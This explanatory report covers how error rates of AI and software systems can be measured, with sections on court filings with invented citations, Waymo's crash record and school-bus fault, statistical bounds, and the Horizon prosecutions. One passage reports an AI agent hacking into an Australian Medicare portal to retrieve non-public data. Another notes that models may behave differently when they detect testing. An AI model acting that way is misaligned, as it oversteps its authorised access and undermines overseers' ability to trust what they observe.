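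The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. That would make permanent damage less of a concern, but the loss could still matter in a hospital that uses AI every day and needs its doctors to cope when the program fails or misses something.

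### Invented citations in court filings

Court filings publicly record what happens when nobody checks AI output properly. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York penalised two lawyers in 2023 for a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Such errors are easy to catch in principle, since anyone with access to a legal database can look up a case.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has been collecting court decisions about AI-invented material since April 2025. His database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 by 23 November 2026. The quarterly numbers have fallen during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117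 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better AI models, and he does not think there are that many cases, all things considered.

Part of this fall may disappear as he finds more decisions. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database held only 690 of them two weeks before the end of 2025, so many of the rest were probably older decisions that he added later.

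A Canadian study described in Law360 Canada searched published decisions by keyword and found seven that flagged non-existent cases in 2024, 80 in 2025, and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026, a pace of about 125 a year. Together these decisions identified at least 211 invented cases.

In January 2026, lawyers at Richards, Layton & Finger, a firm that had prepared for AI errors, filed a brief in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles corporate disputes. The other side pointed out invented quotations and false descriptions of cases. The next day, the lawyer who had signed the brief admitted using AI to revise it without verifying the result, and filed a correction. According to Judge Lori Will's July order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. One cited case was real but did not contain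 the principle the brief attributed to it.

A policy can require people to review AI output, but it does not determine what share of errors they catch. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, by Brinsa, describes a law firm whose policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and where more than 200 employees had completed the firm's training. The lawyer who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee left the citations in a court filing to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then signed it without rechecking them, and the errors reached the judge. In November the court ordered him to pay $2,500 but spared the firm because of its safeguards.

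The Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, imposed the same penalty on a lawyer who had used AI to write much or all of a reply brief. She had not verified the text, and the court found that she was not forthcoming when questioned about it.

### Why the counts do not give a rate

The number of recorded cases depends on much more than how often AI models invent citations:

recorded cases = filings × share written with AI × share of those drafts with an invented citation × share that the filer misses × share that a court notices and records

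An invented example shows how far the count and the error rate can diverge.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Written with AI | 2% | 40% |
| AI drafts with an invented citation | 10% | 2% |
| Missed by the filer | 50% | 50% |
| Noticed and recorded by a court | 20% | 50% |
| Recorded cases | 20 | 200 |

The recorded cases rise tenfold even though the AI's error rate falls by four-fifths.

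Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, in four county courts. In Santa Clara, California, the share with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. AI use has certainly grown, but the exact figure is uncertain because one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings. The researchers therefore calibrated their estimate against filings with known hallucinations and filings from before ChatGPT.

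*Pro Se Automation* reports that people without a lawyer brought 16.8% of US federal civil cases (excluding those by prisoners) in fiscal year 2025, up from a long-run level of about 11%. These people often lack the training and databases to check a citation. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 confirmed or suspected British incidents, 64% of which involved people representing themselves. Neither figure shows whether self-represented people have a higher error rate than lawyers.

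Judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for invented cases. eDiscovery Today doubts that this explains much of the increase, because better detection should also have turned up many more instances from 2023 and 2024. The objection has some merit, but courts rarely reopen old filings to check their citations, so errors that nobody noticed at the time will mostly stay unrecorded.

It is also sometimes unclear whether AI produced a false citation. In the Canadian study, courts found or presumed that AI had invented the cases in 82 of 111 decisions and did not settle the question in the other 29. People misremembered and miscopied citations long before ChatGPT, and Lee warns that an entry in his collection does not establish that anyone used AI.

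Better models are a plausible cause of the recent fall in Charlotin's numbers, but *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently decline. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Filers may also have become more careful, perhaps by using automatic citation checkers like those Liu, Stammbach and Henderson propose for courts in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*. A program that only checks whether a case exists would catch the error in *Mata*, but would miss a real case cited for something it does not contain, as in Delaware.

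Measuring an error rate requires checking a whole population of documents, including those nobody has complained about. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports such an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. Non-existent references rose sharply after language models came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. This is an error rate for published papers, not for the models, because it also depends on how many authors used AI and how carefully they checked its references.

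## What a record with few or no known errors shows

The number of recorded errors can rise while a system's error rate falls, and a system that errs often can have no recorded errors. A record with no known errors is good evidence of a low error rate only if the system has had many chances to err and somebody would have noticed when it did. For example, Waymo's driverless taxis have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, but their crash record did not show that in the autumn of 2025 they had started driving past stopped school buses.

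### When silence is evidence

Failing to find evidence of something suggests that it is absent, unless the evidence would probably have stayed hidden anyway. For example, someone who searches a small drawer and finds no key can conclude that the key is elsewhere, but someone who only glances across a field can't rule out that the key is there.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this precise. Suppose a system is either sound, meaning that it never makes serious errors, or faulty. If a year passes without a known error, then

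odds that it is faulty now = odds beforehand × chance that a faulty system has a clean year

A year with no known errors multiplies the odds that a system is faulty by the chance that a faulty system would have such a year. (The full formula also divides by the chance that a sound system would have one, which is 1.) If a faulty system would have a clean year only 1% of the time, the odds fall to a hundredth of what they were, but if it would have one 90% of the time, they hardly change.

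### The rule of three

Most systems make some errors, so it is more useful to ask how high the error rate could be. Suppose a system errs with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance that it makes no error at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is just 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

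p ≈ 3/n

After 300 outputs without an error, a system's error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 error-free outputs. A system with an error rate above the bound would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is about three divided by the number of outputs.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future use. A hospital that tests a program on 300 easy scans learns only how well the program does on easy scans. The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed every error.

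### Waymo's serious crashes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas. On its safety data page, Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The table covers crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, whoever was at fault. The crash counts and expected numbers are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages.

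| | Million miles | Human rate per million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.39 | 32.6 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 10.1 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 1.9 | 0 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.21 | about 58 | 3 |

Waymo has had no serious crashes in three areas, but the strength of that evidence varies widely. When crashes are rare and independent, the chance of having none is e^(−expected number). Over the 8.6 million miles Waymo drove in Atlanta, human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 serious crashes, so they would have none about 15% of the time (e^−1.9). Waymo's clean record there is therefore weak evidence. By the rule of three, its true rate in Atlanta could be as high as 3/8.6, or 0.35 per million miles, which is worse than the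 human rate.

In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had a clean record only about once in 20,000 times. The upper bound on the rate is 0.045 per million miles, less than a third of the human rate. Austin falls in between: human drivers would have had about a 3% chance of a clean record, and the upper bound is 0.14, slightly below the human rate.

In an earlier release, Waymo (2026) singled out Atlanta, where its cars had driven 5.4 million miles without a serious crash. Typical drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance, and at that rate there would be none 30% of the time by chance. More common kinds of crash provide much better evidence. By June 2026, Waymo's cars in Atlanta had been in about seven crashes with any reported injury, compared with roughly 56 expected for typical drivers.

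Overall, Waymo's cars had three serious crashes, 95% fewer than expected for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true rate could be higher than the observed one. The 95% upper bound is 7.75/n for three events, compared with 3/n for none, and even at that limit the cars would have 87% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

Waymo's reported reduction in serious crashes has grown with each release. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) gives 91% over nearly 100 million miles by mid-2025. Waymo (2026) reported 92% over 170 million miles, then 94% over 220 million in its next release. Each release includes all the miles in the one before, so the figures do not independently confirm one another.

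The new miles in each release are more informative. The published figures imply that Waymo's running total of serious crashes was three at the end of December 2025 and still three at the end of March and June 2026. If so, Waymo had no new serious crashes in about 100 million miles over those six months, while human drivers would have had about 20 in the same distance. Some may still be added, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report confirming this, and lists the severity as unknown if the report hasn't arrived by publication.

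### How fair the comparison is

Waymo employees produced most of the research behind these figures, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample there was small.

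The researchers in that study also had to read driverless car companies' crash reports and judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. This was necessary because the companies must report even minor crashes, while human drivers fail to report about half of theirs. The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo because its competitors do not publish their mileage, as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes.

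Insurance claims do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Newer cars alone therefore do not explain the difference.

In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu of the University of Michigan points out that Waymo has driven mostly on city streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo's human benchmark addresses much of this objection by excluding motorways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. But the benchmark cannot adjust for time of day, and none of the five areas has much snow. The record therefore supports a safety claim about city streets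 in mild climates.

Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, observes that Waymo's cars in California drive about half their miles empty. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so a lower injury rate does not necessarily mean better driving. Empty miles probably explain part of the fall in injuries, but they cannot explain the 82% fall in crashes that set off an airbag or the 93% fall in crashes that injured pedestrians.

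Waymo's cars were involved in two fatal crashes in their first 127 million miles, which is not evidence that they are worse than human drivers. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to show that they are better. It was not directly responsible for either crash. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, calculates that Waymo's death rate is higher than that of American drivers, who drive about 80 million miles per death. But at the human rate, one would expect 1.6 deaths in 127 million miles, and two or more would occur nearly half the time. The comparison also puts Waymo at a disadvantage. If two human drivers collide and one dies, the national figure counts one death against the miles of both cars, while a fatal crash between a Waymo and another car counts entirely against Waymo's miles.

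A comparison with human drivers also depends on which drivers are chosen. A report by the group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo has a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's taxis and other hired cars. Miller, who writes a transport newsletter, says the claim is wrong. By Waymo's own count, it has had three serious crashes in 271 million miles, so the claim would be right only if New York's professional drivers averaged more than 90 million miles per serious crash.

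### The school buses of Austin

American law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing the road. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users will do. The cars already had a rule against obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing it, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

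This account comes from Waymo's submission in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Waymo learned of the first case on 22 September and installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. In December it recalled all 3,067 affected vehicles (a recall can consist of a software update). It knew of 12 police citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

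The fault did not affect the crash statistics, because passing a school bus illegally is not a crash. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once in 10,000 miles and passes it illegally 1% of the time. That would be one violation per million miles, more than Waymo's rate of crashes with any injury (0.67 per million), but the crash record would still look excellent. The crash rate is also an average over many versions of the software. At Waymo's pace at the time, roughly two million miles a week, the cars drove about 18 million miles with the fault, or 7% of the total.

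Austin's school district reported five more violations in November, after Waymo had updated its software to correct the problem, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were boarding and leaving buses, but the company refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district had counted 20 incidents by 1 December and, according to Education Week (2026), 23 by late January.

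At least one of the later cases had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary page from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause. Five human drivers also illegally passed the bus during that stop, so Waymo could still be better than people at this task. Investigators would need to know how many stopped buses each group encountered to find out. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about incident reports in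 general, and treats studies that relate incidents to miles driven as stronger evidence.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the correction was complete. The size of that majority is unknown because, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes, the total number of incidents is not public.

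Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). In Austin, the lack of citations is informative because cameras on the buses film the cars that pass them. The district recorded three incidents in under two months after 1 December. At that rate, it would have recorded seven or eight more in the four or five months of school between April and early November. If the district and the police were still checking the footage as before, zero incidents would be very unlikely unless the cars had improved.

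Waymo has since recalled vehicles for other faults. It issued one recall because its cars sometimes slowed for a flooded lane on faster roads but did not stop (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). In June 2026, Waymo issued another over how its cars behaved around construction zones on motorways (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only ordinary streets, so it would not have included a crash in one of those zones.

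### Errors that nobody notices

The detection probability is the chance that somebody notices and records an error a system has made. The cameras on Austin's buses make this probability fairly high. A district without cameras would depend on bus drivers or passers-by to report violations, so it would probably record far fewer from the same software. NHTSA opened its original investigation after media reports of a single incident in Atlanta. It judged it likely that similar incidents had already happened, given how many miles the cars were driving.

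The next table applies Bayes' rule to a hypothetical system. Before the year begins, its owner thinks the system is equally likely to be sound or to make ten serious errors a year. Nobody reports an error that year.

| Chance of noticing each error | Chance that a faulty system has a clean year | Probability that the system is faulty after a clean year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 35% | 26% |
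| 1% | 90% | 47% |

If an AI system initially has a 50% chance of having a fault that causes errors, how much a year with no known errors shows depends on how many errors people notice. Such a year practically rules out the fault if people notice half of all errors, but leaves its probability close to 50% if they notice one in 100.

The rule of three needs the same correction. If people notice each error with probability d, a trial produces a known error with probability p × d, so the bound becomes

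p ≈ 3/(n × d)

If recipients notice every error, an office that sends out 10,000 AI-written letters without a complaint can conclude that fewer than 0.03% of them contained one. If recipients notice only one in 100 errors, up to 3% of the letters could be wrong.

Few organisations know how likely they are to detect an error. British police chiefs, for example, had no reports of wrongful arrests from searches of the Police National Database, but nobody had counted the people questioned after a false match. Detection also depends on the kind of error. A patient will probably notice if a note records the wrong leg, but may never notice if it leaves out a family history of heart disease.

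### A break-in that took months to surface

In 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the agency responsible for the site learned of it 12 weeks later. OpenAI was running the agent internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June the agent, which was researching medical spending, tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

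OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the message almost 36 hours later. The public learned of the break-in later that month, and the prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

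In July, the portal's operator knew of no break-in by an AI agent, but one had happened without being detected, so the operator's clean record was no evidence that the portal was secure. OpenAI's logs contained evidence of the break-in, but OpenAI had not yet looked for it. The later review made detection more likely, which is possible only if a developer keeps detailed records. This one case does not show how many similar cases remain undiscovered.

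*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-4, describes widespread weaknesses in monitoring. The report draws on three workshops with AI companies, researchers and government agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. Participants complained that no trusted standards exist for monitoring AI after release, and that it is often unclear what to measure or what to do when something looks wrong. One said that efforts to track incidents depend heavily on news coverage. Public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria, so their totals are hard to compare.

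Information also fails to reach the people who could use it. A model's developer often doesn't know how other companies use it, and privacy law or promises to customers may prevent those companies from sharing their logs. Employees may use AI services through personal accounts that their employer cannot see. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure how many errors go unnoticed, but their findings are a good reason not to assume that the probability of detection is high.

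### Failure rates too low to test

Even if every failure is detected, testing cannot establish extremely low failure rates in a reasonable time. Two papers from 1993 made this argument about software for aircraft and other systems on which lives depend. The usual target for the most dangerous failures in aviation is fewer than one per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand machines running in parallel.

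Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also argued that combining separately written versions of a program does not reduce the testing needed to prove a very low failure rate. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and the machine follows the majority. If each version fails once in 10,000 cases and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in 100 million. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and proving that the failures are independent enough would take as much testing as proving the final failure rate directly.

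Littlewood and Strigini asked what a failure-free period allows one to predict. Suppose a system has run for a time t without failing, and every possible failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand. Then

chance of no failure in a further time s = t/(t + s)

If a system that has run for some time without a failure has an even chance of running as long again without one, then Waymo's 67 million miles in Los Angeles without a serious crash give it an even chance of another 67 million. That record is impressive for a taxi service, but no aviation regulator would accept even odds that a fleet of aircraft would fly as long again without a disaster.

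In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. If the cars were only 20% safer than people, showing the difference would take about 11 billion miles, because deaths would still occur at nearly the human rate.

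If human drivers average 80 million miles per death, a fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 240 million miles to show that it has a lower death rate. Waymo's fleet is now so large that this distance no longer looks impractical, but its cars have already been in fatal crashes. With two deaths, the upper bound on the death rate after n miles is 6.3/n instead of 3/n, so the fleet would need about 500 million miles. Koopman, quoted by Zipper, estimates that a clear comparison will take about two billion miles.

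### Prior evidence, simulation and random audits

One reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. Evidence from elsewhere can count as extra miles. If earlier evidence is worth m miles without a failure, and a fleet then drives n more, the rule of three becomes

p ≈ 3/(m + n)

Waymo's record in Los Angeles helps a great deal in estimating its crash rate in Atlanta, because its cars run the same kind of software in both cities. If each clean mile in Los Angeles counts as even a tenth of a mile in Atlanta, Atlanta's 8.6 million miles become 15.3 million, and the upper bound falls from 0.35 to 0.20 serious crashes per million miles, just below the human rate. The weak point is the choice of a tenth, which is a judgement about how similar the two cities are.

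Littlewood and Strigini recognised that prior evidence is legitimate but doubted that it could support the most extreme claims. If the target is one failure per billion hours and engineers can test for 10,000, prior evidence has to substitute for practically all of the three billion hours required, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on what people believed before the test.

Simulation can also save time, because it can test a system on thousands of dangerous situations that it would rarely meet on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This supports the view that Waymo's cars will also have fewer fatal crashes, although they have not driven enough miles to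 prove it.

An overall failure rate calculated from simulations covers only the situations that somebody thought to include, so it can be very low even if the system handles some other situation badly. Waymo says that every major update goes through simulations and road tests, yet it released the August 2025 software with the school-bus fault. The company also validated the correction before installing it, but the violations continued.

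Random audits can find errors that nobody has complained about. An organisation draws a random sample of a system's outputs and has experts check each one thoroughly. If a government office sends a million AI-written letters a year and finds no errors in a random sample of 3,000, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.1% are wrong. That still allows for up to 1,000 wrong letters a year, so audits measure moderate error rates well but are poor at ruling out rare disasters. The experts also need access to the facts of each case, because a well-written letter can still state the wrong pension.

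Audits can also measure the detection probability. Suppose two reviewers independently check the same documents. One finds 40 errors and the other 30, and 20 errors appear on both lists. The first reviewer caught 20 of the second one's 30, which suggests a detection probability of about two-thirds and a total of about 60 errors. Together they found 50, so both missed about ten. If some errors are hard for anyone to find, the true total is higher. An organisation can also plant errors and count how many its staff catch, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

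### Why each update weakens the record

A record is evidence about the software that produced it. After a developer changes the software, the old record still shows that the developer has built good systems before, but it can't reveal a fault introduced by the change. Suppose one release in 50 of a company's self-driving software introduces a serious fault. On the day of a new release, the probability of such a fault is 2%, whether the company's cars have driven ten million miles without a known error or ten billion, and only experience with the new version can lower it.

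Koopman therefore suggests that companies "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo combines data from all its software versions, arguing that smaller portions of the data would have less statistical power and that researchers have long grouped different versions of safety technology together. Combining the data is reasonable for measuring Waymo's effect on road safety so far, but less suitable for judging the software now on the road.

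Building a new safety record after a software change takes less time as the fleet grows. Waymo's cars now drive more than four million miles a week, and Waymo corrected its faulty August 2025 release 11 weeks later. In 11 weeks at the current rate, the fleet would drive about 44 million miles, over which human drivers would have about nine serious crashes. If the cars had none, that alone would be strong evidence that the current version is better than human drivers on average.

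Gathering evidence for an individual city would take longer. According to an earlier version of Waymo's data page, its cars had driven 37.9 million miles in Los Angeles by December 2025, so they drove another 29.2 million in the first half of 2026. Human drivers would have had about 4.4 serious crashes over that distance, with about a 1% chance of having none. Over half that distance, the chance of having none would have been 11%, so a record that reset every three months would provide only weak evidence for the city.

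Resetting the record after each software change is hardly practical for deaths. Even with no deaths, Waymo's fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles to show that it is no worse than human drivers. That would take more than a year at the present pace, and Waymo would almost certainly have changed the software again by then.

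## Machine output as evidence in court

When nobody has measured how often a machine errs, whether a court believes its output often depends on who has to prove what. Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer worked properly unless there is evidence that it did not. This presumption helped convict hundreds of innocent people, because defendants had to cast doubt on a computer system without being able to see the records of its faults. American federal courts require a party who calls an expert witness to show that the expert's methods are reliable, but they have no clear equivalent for machine output presented without an expert.

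### How England came to presume that computers work

The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out the old test for using computer records in criminal cases, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. The party relying on a record had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think it inaccurate because of improper use of the computer. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault had not affected the record.

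Section 69 was often easy to satisfy. In *R v Shephard* (1993) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a store detective could vouch for a shop's tills, because the witness only had to be familiar with the system and did not need to understand computers. But section 69 could cause expensive arguments about irrelevant faults. In 1997 the same court had to decide whether a wrong clock in a breath-testing machine made its alcohol readings inadmissible, and ruled that it did not.

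That year the Law Commission, which advises on changes to the law, concluded that section 69 served "no useful purpose" and recommended repealing it without a replacement. Parliament repealed it in 1999, with effect from 2000. Courts then applied to computers an older presumption of reliability, which they had used for mechanical instruments such as traffic lights. Under it, a court assumes that a computer worked correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If there is such evidence, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the system was reliable.

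Stephen Mason, who edits a textbook on electronic evidence for lawyers, quotes a 1997 report in which the Law Commission asked how realistic it was to expect evidence of a malfunction from defendants who knew nothing about how the machine worked. The Commission answered that courts would ask for very little from a defendant who could not be expected to produce more. The fairness of the new rule therefore depended on judges applying it as the Commission predicted.

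Mason's main technical objection is that the presumption ignores the difference between hardware and software. A broken bulb in a traffic light is easy to see, but a programming mistake may be present from the first day, cause a failure only after an unusual sequence of keystrokes, and leave the machine looking normal. Mason also cites James Christie, who compared the Commission's report with its sources and concluded that the Commission had misunderstood or misrepresented them. The Post Office was among the bodies that had asked for the repeal.

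### The Horizon prosecutions

Horizon was accounting software with no AI in it. The Post Office introduced it in 1999 to record its branches' sales and cash, and the technology company Fujitsu ran it. Self-employed sub-postmasters managed most branches and had to repay any losses they were responsible for. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often treated it as theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

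The Post Office accused Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, and she blamed Horizon. Her lawyers asked several times for records of the system's faults and received only some of them. In October 2010 a jury convicted her of theft. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Shortly before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had met to discuss a bug that had upset the accounts of about 40 branches. A note of that meeting, which Misra's defence never saw, included a warning that the bug might affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures.

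When the prosecution produced a figure from Horizon, the court presumed that the system had worked, and defendants like Misra needed evidence of a fault to challenge that presumption. The evidence was in Fujitsu's error logs and the Post Office's files, but a defendant who asked for them had to explain which fault she was looking for, which she could not do without the logs. Her own screen showed the same shortfall whether the cause was theft, a miscount or a bug.

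Claimants obtained Fujitsu's records only when 555 of them sued the Post Office together. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that software errors could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts, as Mason reports. The judge also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch data remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute.

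The presumption was only one cause of these convictions. Prosecutors already had a duty to hand over material that might help the defence, and the Court of Appeal based its decision on the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose. Many defendants had pleaded guilty, often to avoid a more serious charge, so no court examined the evidence against them.

Keeping section 69 might not have protected the other defendants. For years after its repeal, Fujitsu employees continued to sign witness statements saying, in almost the words of the old law, that the computer had been operating properly. Since a store detective's evidence was enough to show that a till was reliable, a Fujitsu employee's evidence could have been enough for Horizon. A useful rule would have had to require disclosure of the error logs as well as a witness's assurance.

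### Attempts to change the presumption

In May 2022 a justice minister said the government had no plans to review the presumption, because it applied widely and defendants could rebut it. In January 2025, however, the next government asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose, how hard it was to rebut, and what should replace it.

The UK government proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as output from automated fraud detectors and accounting systems like Horizon. The proposal would exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, digital photographs, breathalyser readouts and reports of data extracted from mobile phones.

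Some limit is sensible, because otherwise a prosecutor might have to prove that a phone worked in every case involving a threatening message. But the proposed line is hard to draw, because a breathalyser calculates an alcohol level from a sensor signal, and a phone extraction report depends on a program that interprets the phone's databases. Software errors can make either one wrong. Breathalysers at least need official approval before the police can use them, which is a better reason for exempting them than calling their results recordings.

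The House of Lords, now only the upper chamber of Parliament, discussed the subject again on 10 March 2026 while debating the Victims and Courts Bill. Excerpts in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) indicate that the government planned to leave the presumption in place and act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases run. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-time campaigner for the sub-postmasters, called it an "absurdity" that the law would still presume computer evidence reliable. He also asked for a matching change in civil cases. Lee Castleton's case shows why civil cases matter too. He represented himself when the Post Office sued him for about £26,000, lost in 2007, and went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay about £321,000 in costs.

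Baroness Kidron called the plan a "quick fix" and asked how an accused person could make a case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. Procedural rules could help if they made prosecutors disclose fault records early and automatically. They would help less when the system's owner keeps no such records, because the presumption would still favour the prosecution.

Lord Beamish said he thought the 2025 consultation had ended up in the "too hard to deal with" category. He also raised the cases of people convicted on evidence from Capture, an earlier Post Office program that ran from floppy disks on single computers. There are fewer than 30 of these cases, and the Post Office is opposing the first to reach the Court of Appeal. In June an influential group told the Post Office that there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions are unsafe (Flinders, 2026, *Post Office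 Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*).

### Experts, machines and the gap between them in American law

American federal courts start from the opposite end when an expert gives evidence. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party calling the expert to show that four things are more likely than not:

- The testimony will help the judge or jury.
- It rests on sufficient facts or data.
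- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- The expert has applied them reliably to the case.

The best-known guidance on what counts as reliable comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the US Supreme Court told judges to consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its "known or potential" rate of error is, whether standards control its use, and whether experts in the field generally accept it. The Court described the list as flexible and set no maximum error rate, so a judge may admit evidence from a method whose error rate nobody has measured if the other considerations favour it. But the lack of a measurement counts against the party relying on the method, whereas under the English presumption it counts against the other side.

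A machine's output can reach an American jury without meeting this test. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the output of a process by describing the process and showing that it "produces an accurate result". The standard is low, since the judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably find the item to be what the party claims. Under Rule 902(13), a written certificate can authenticate the output without a live witness.

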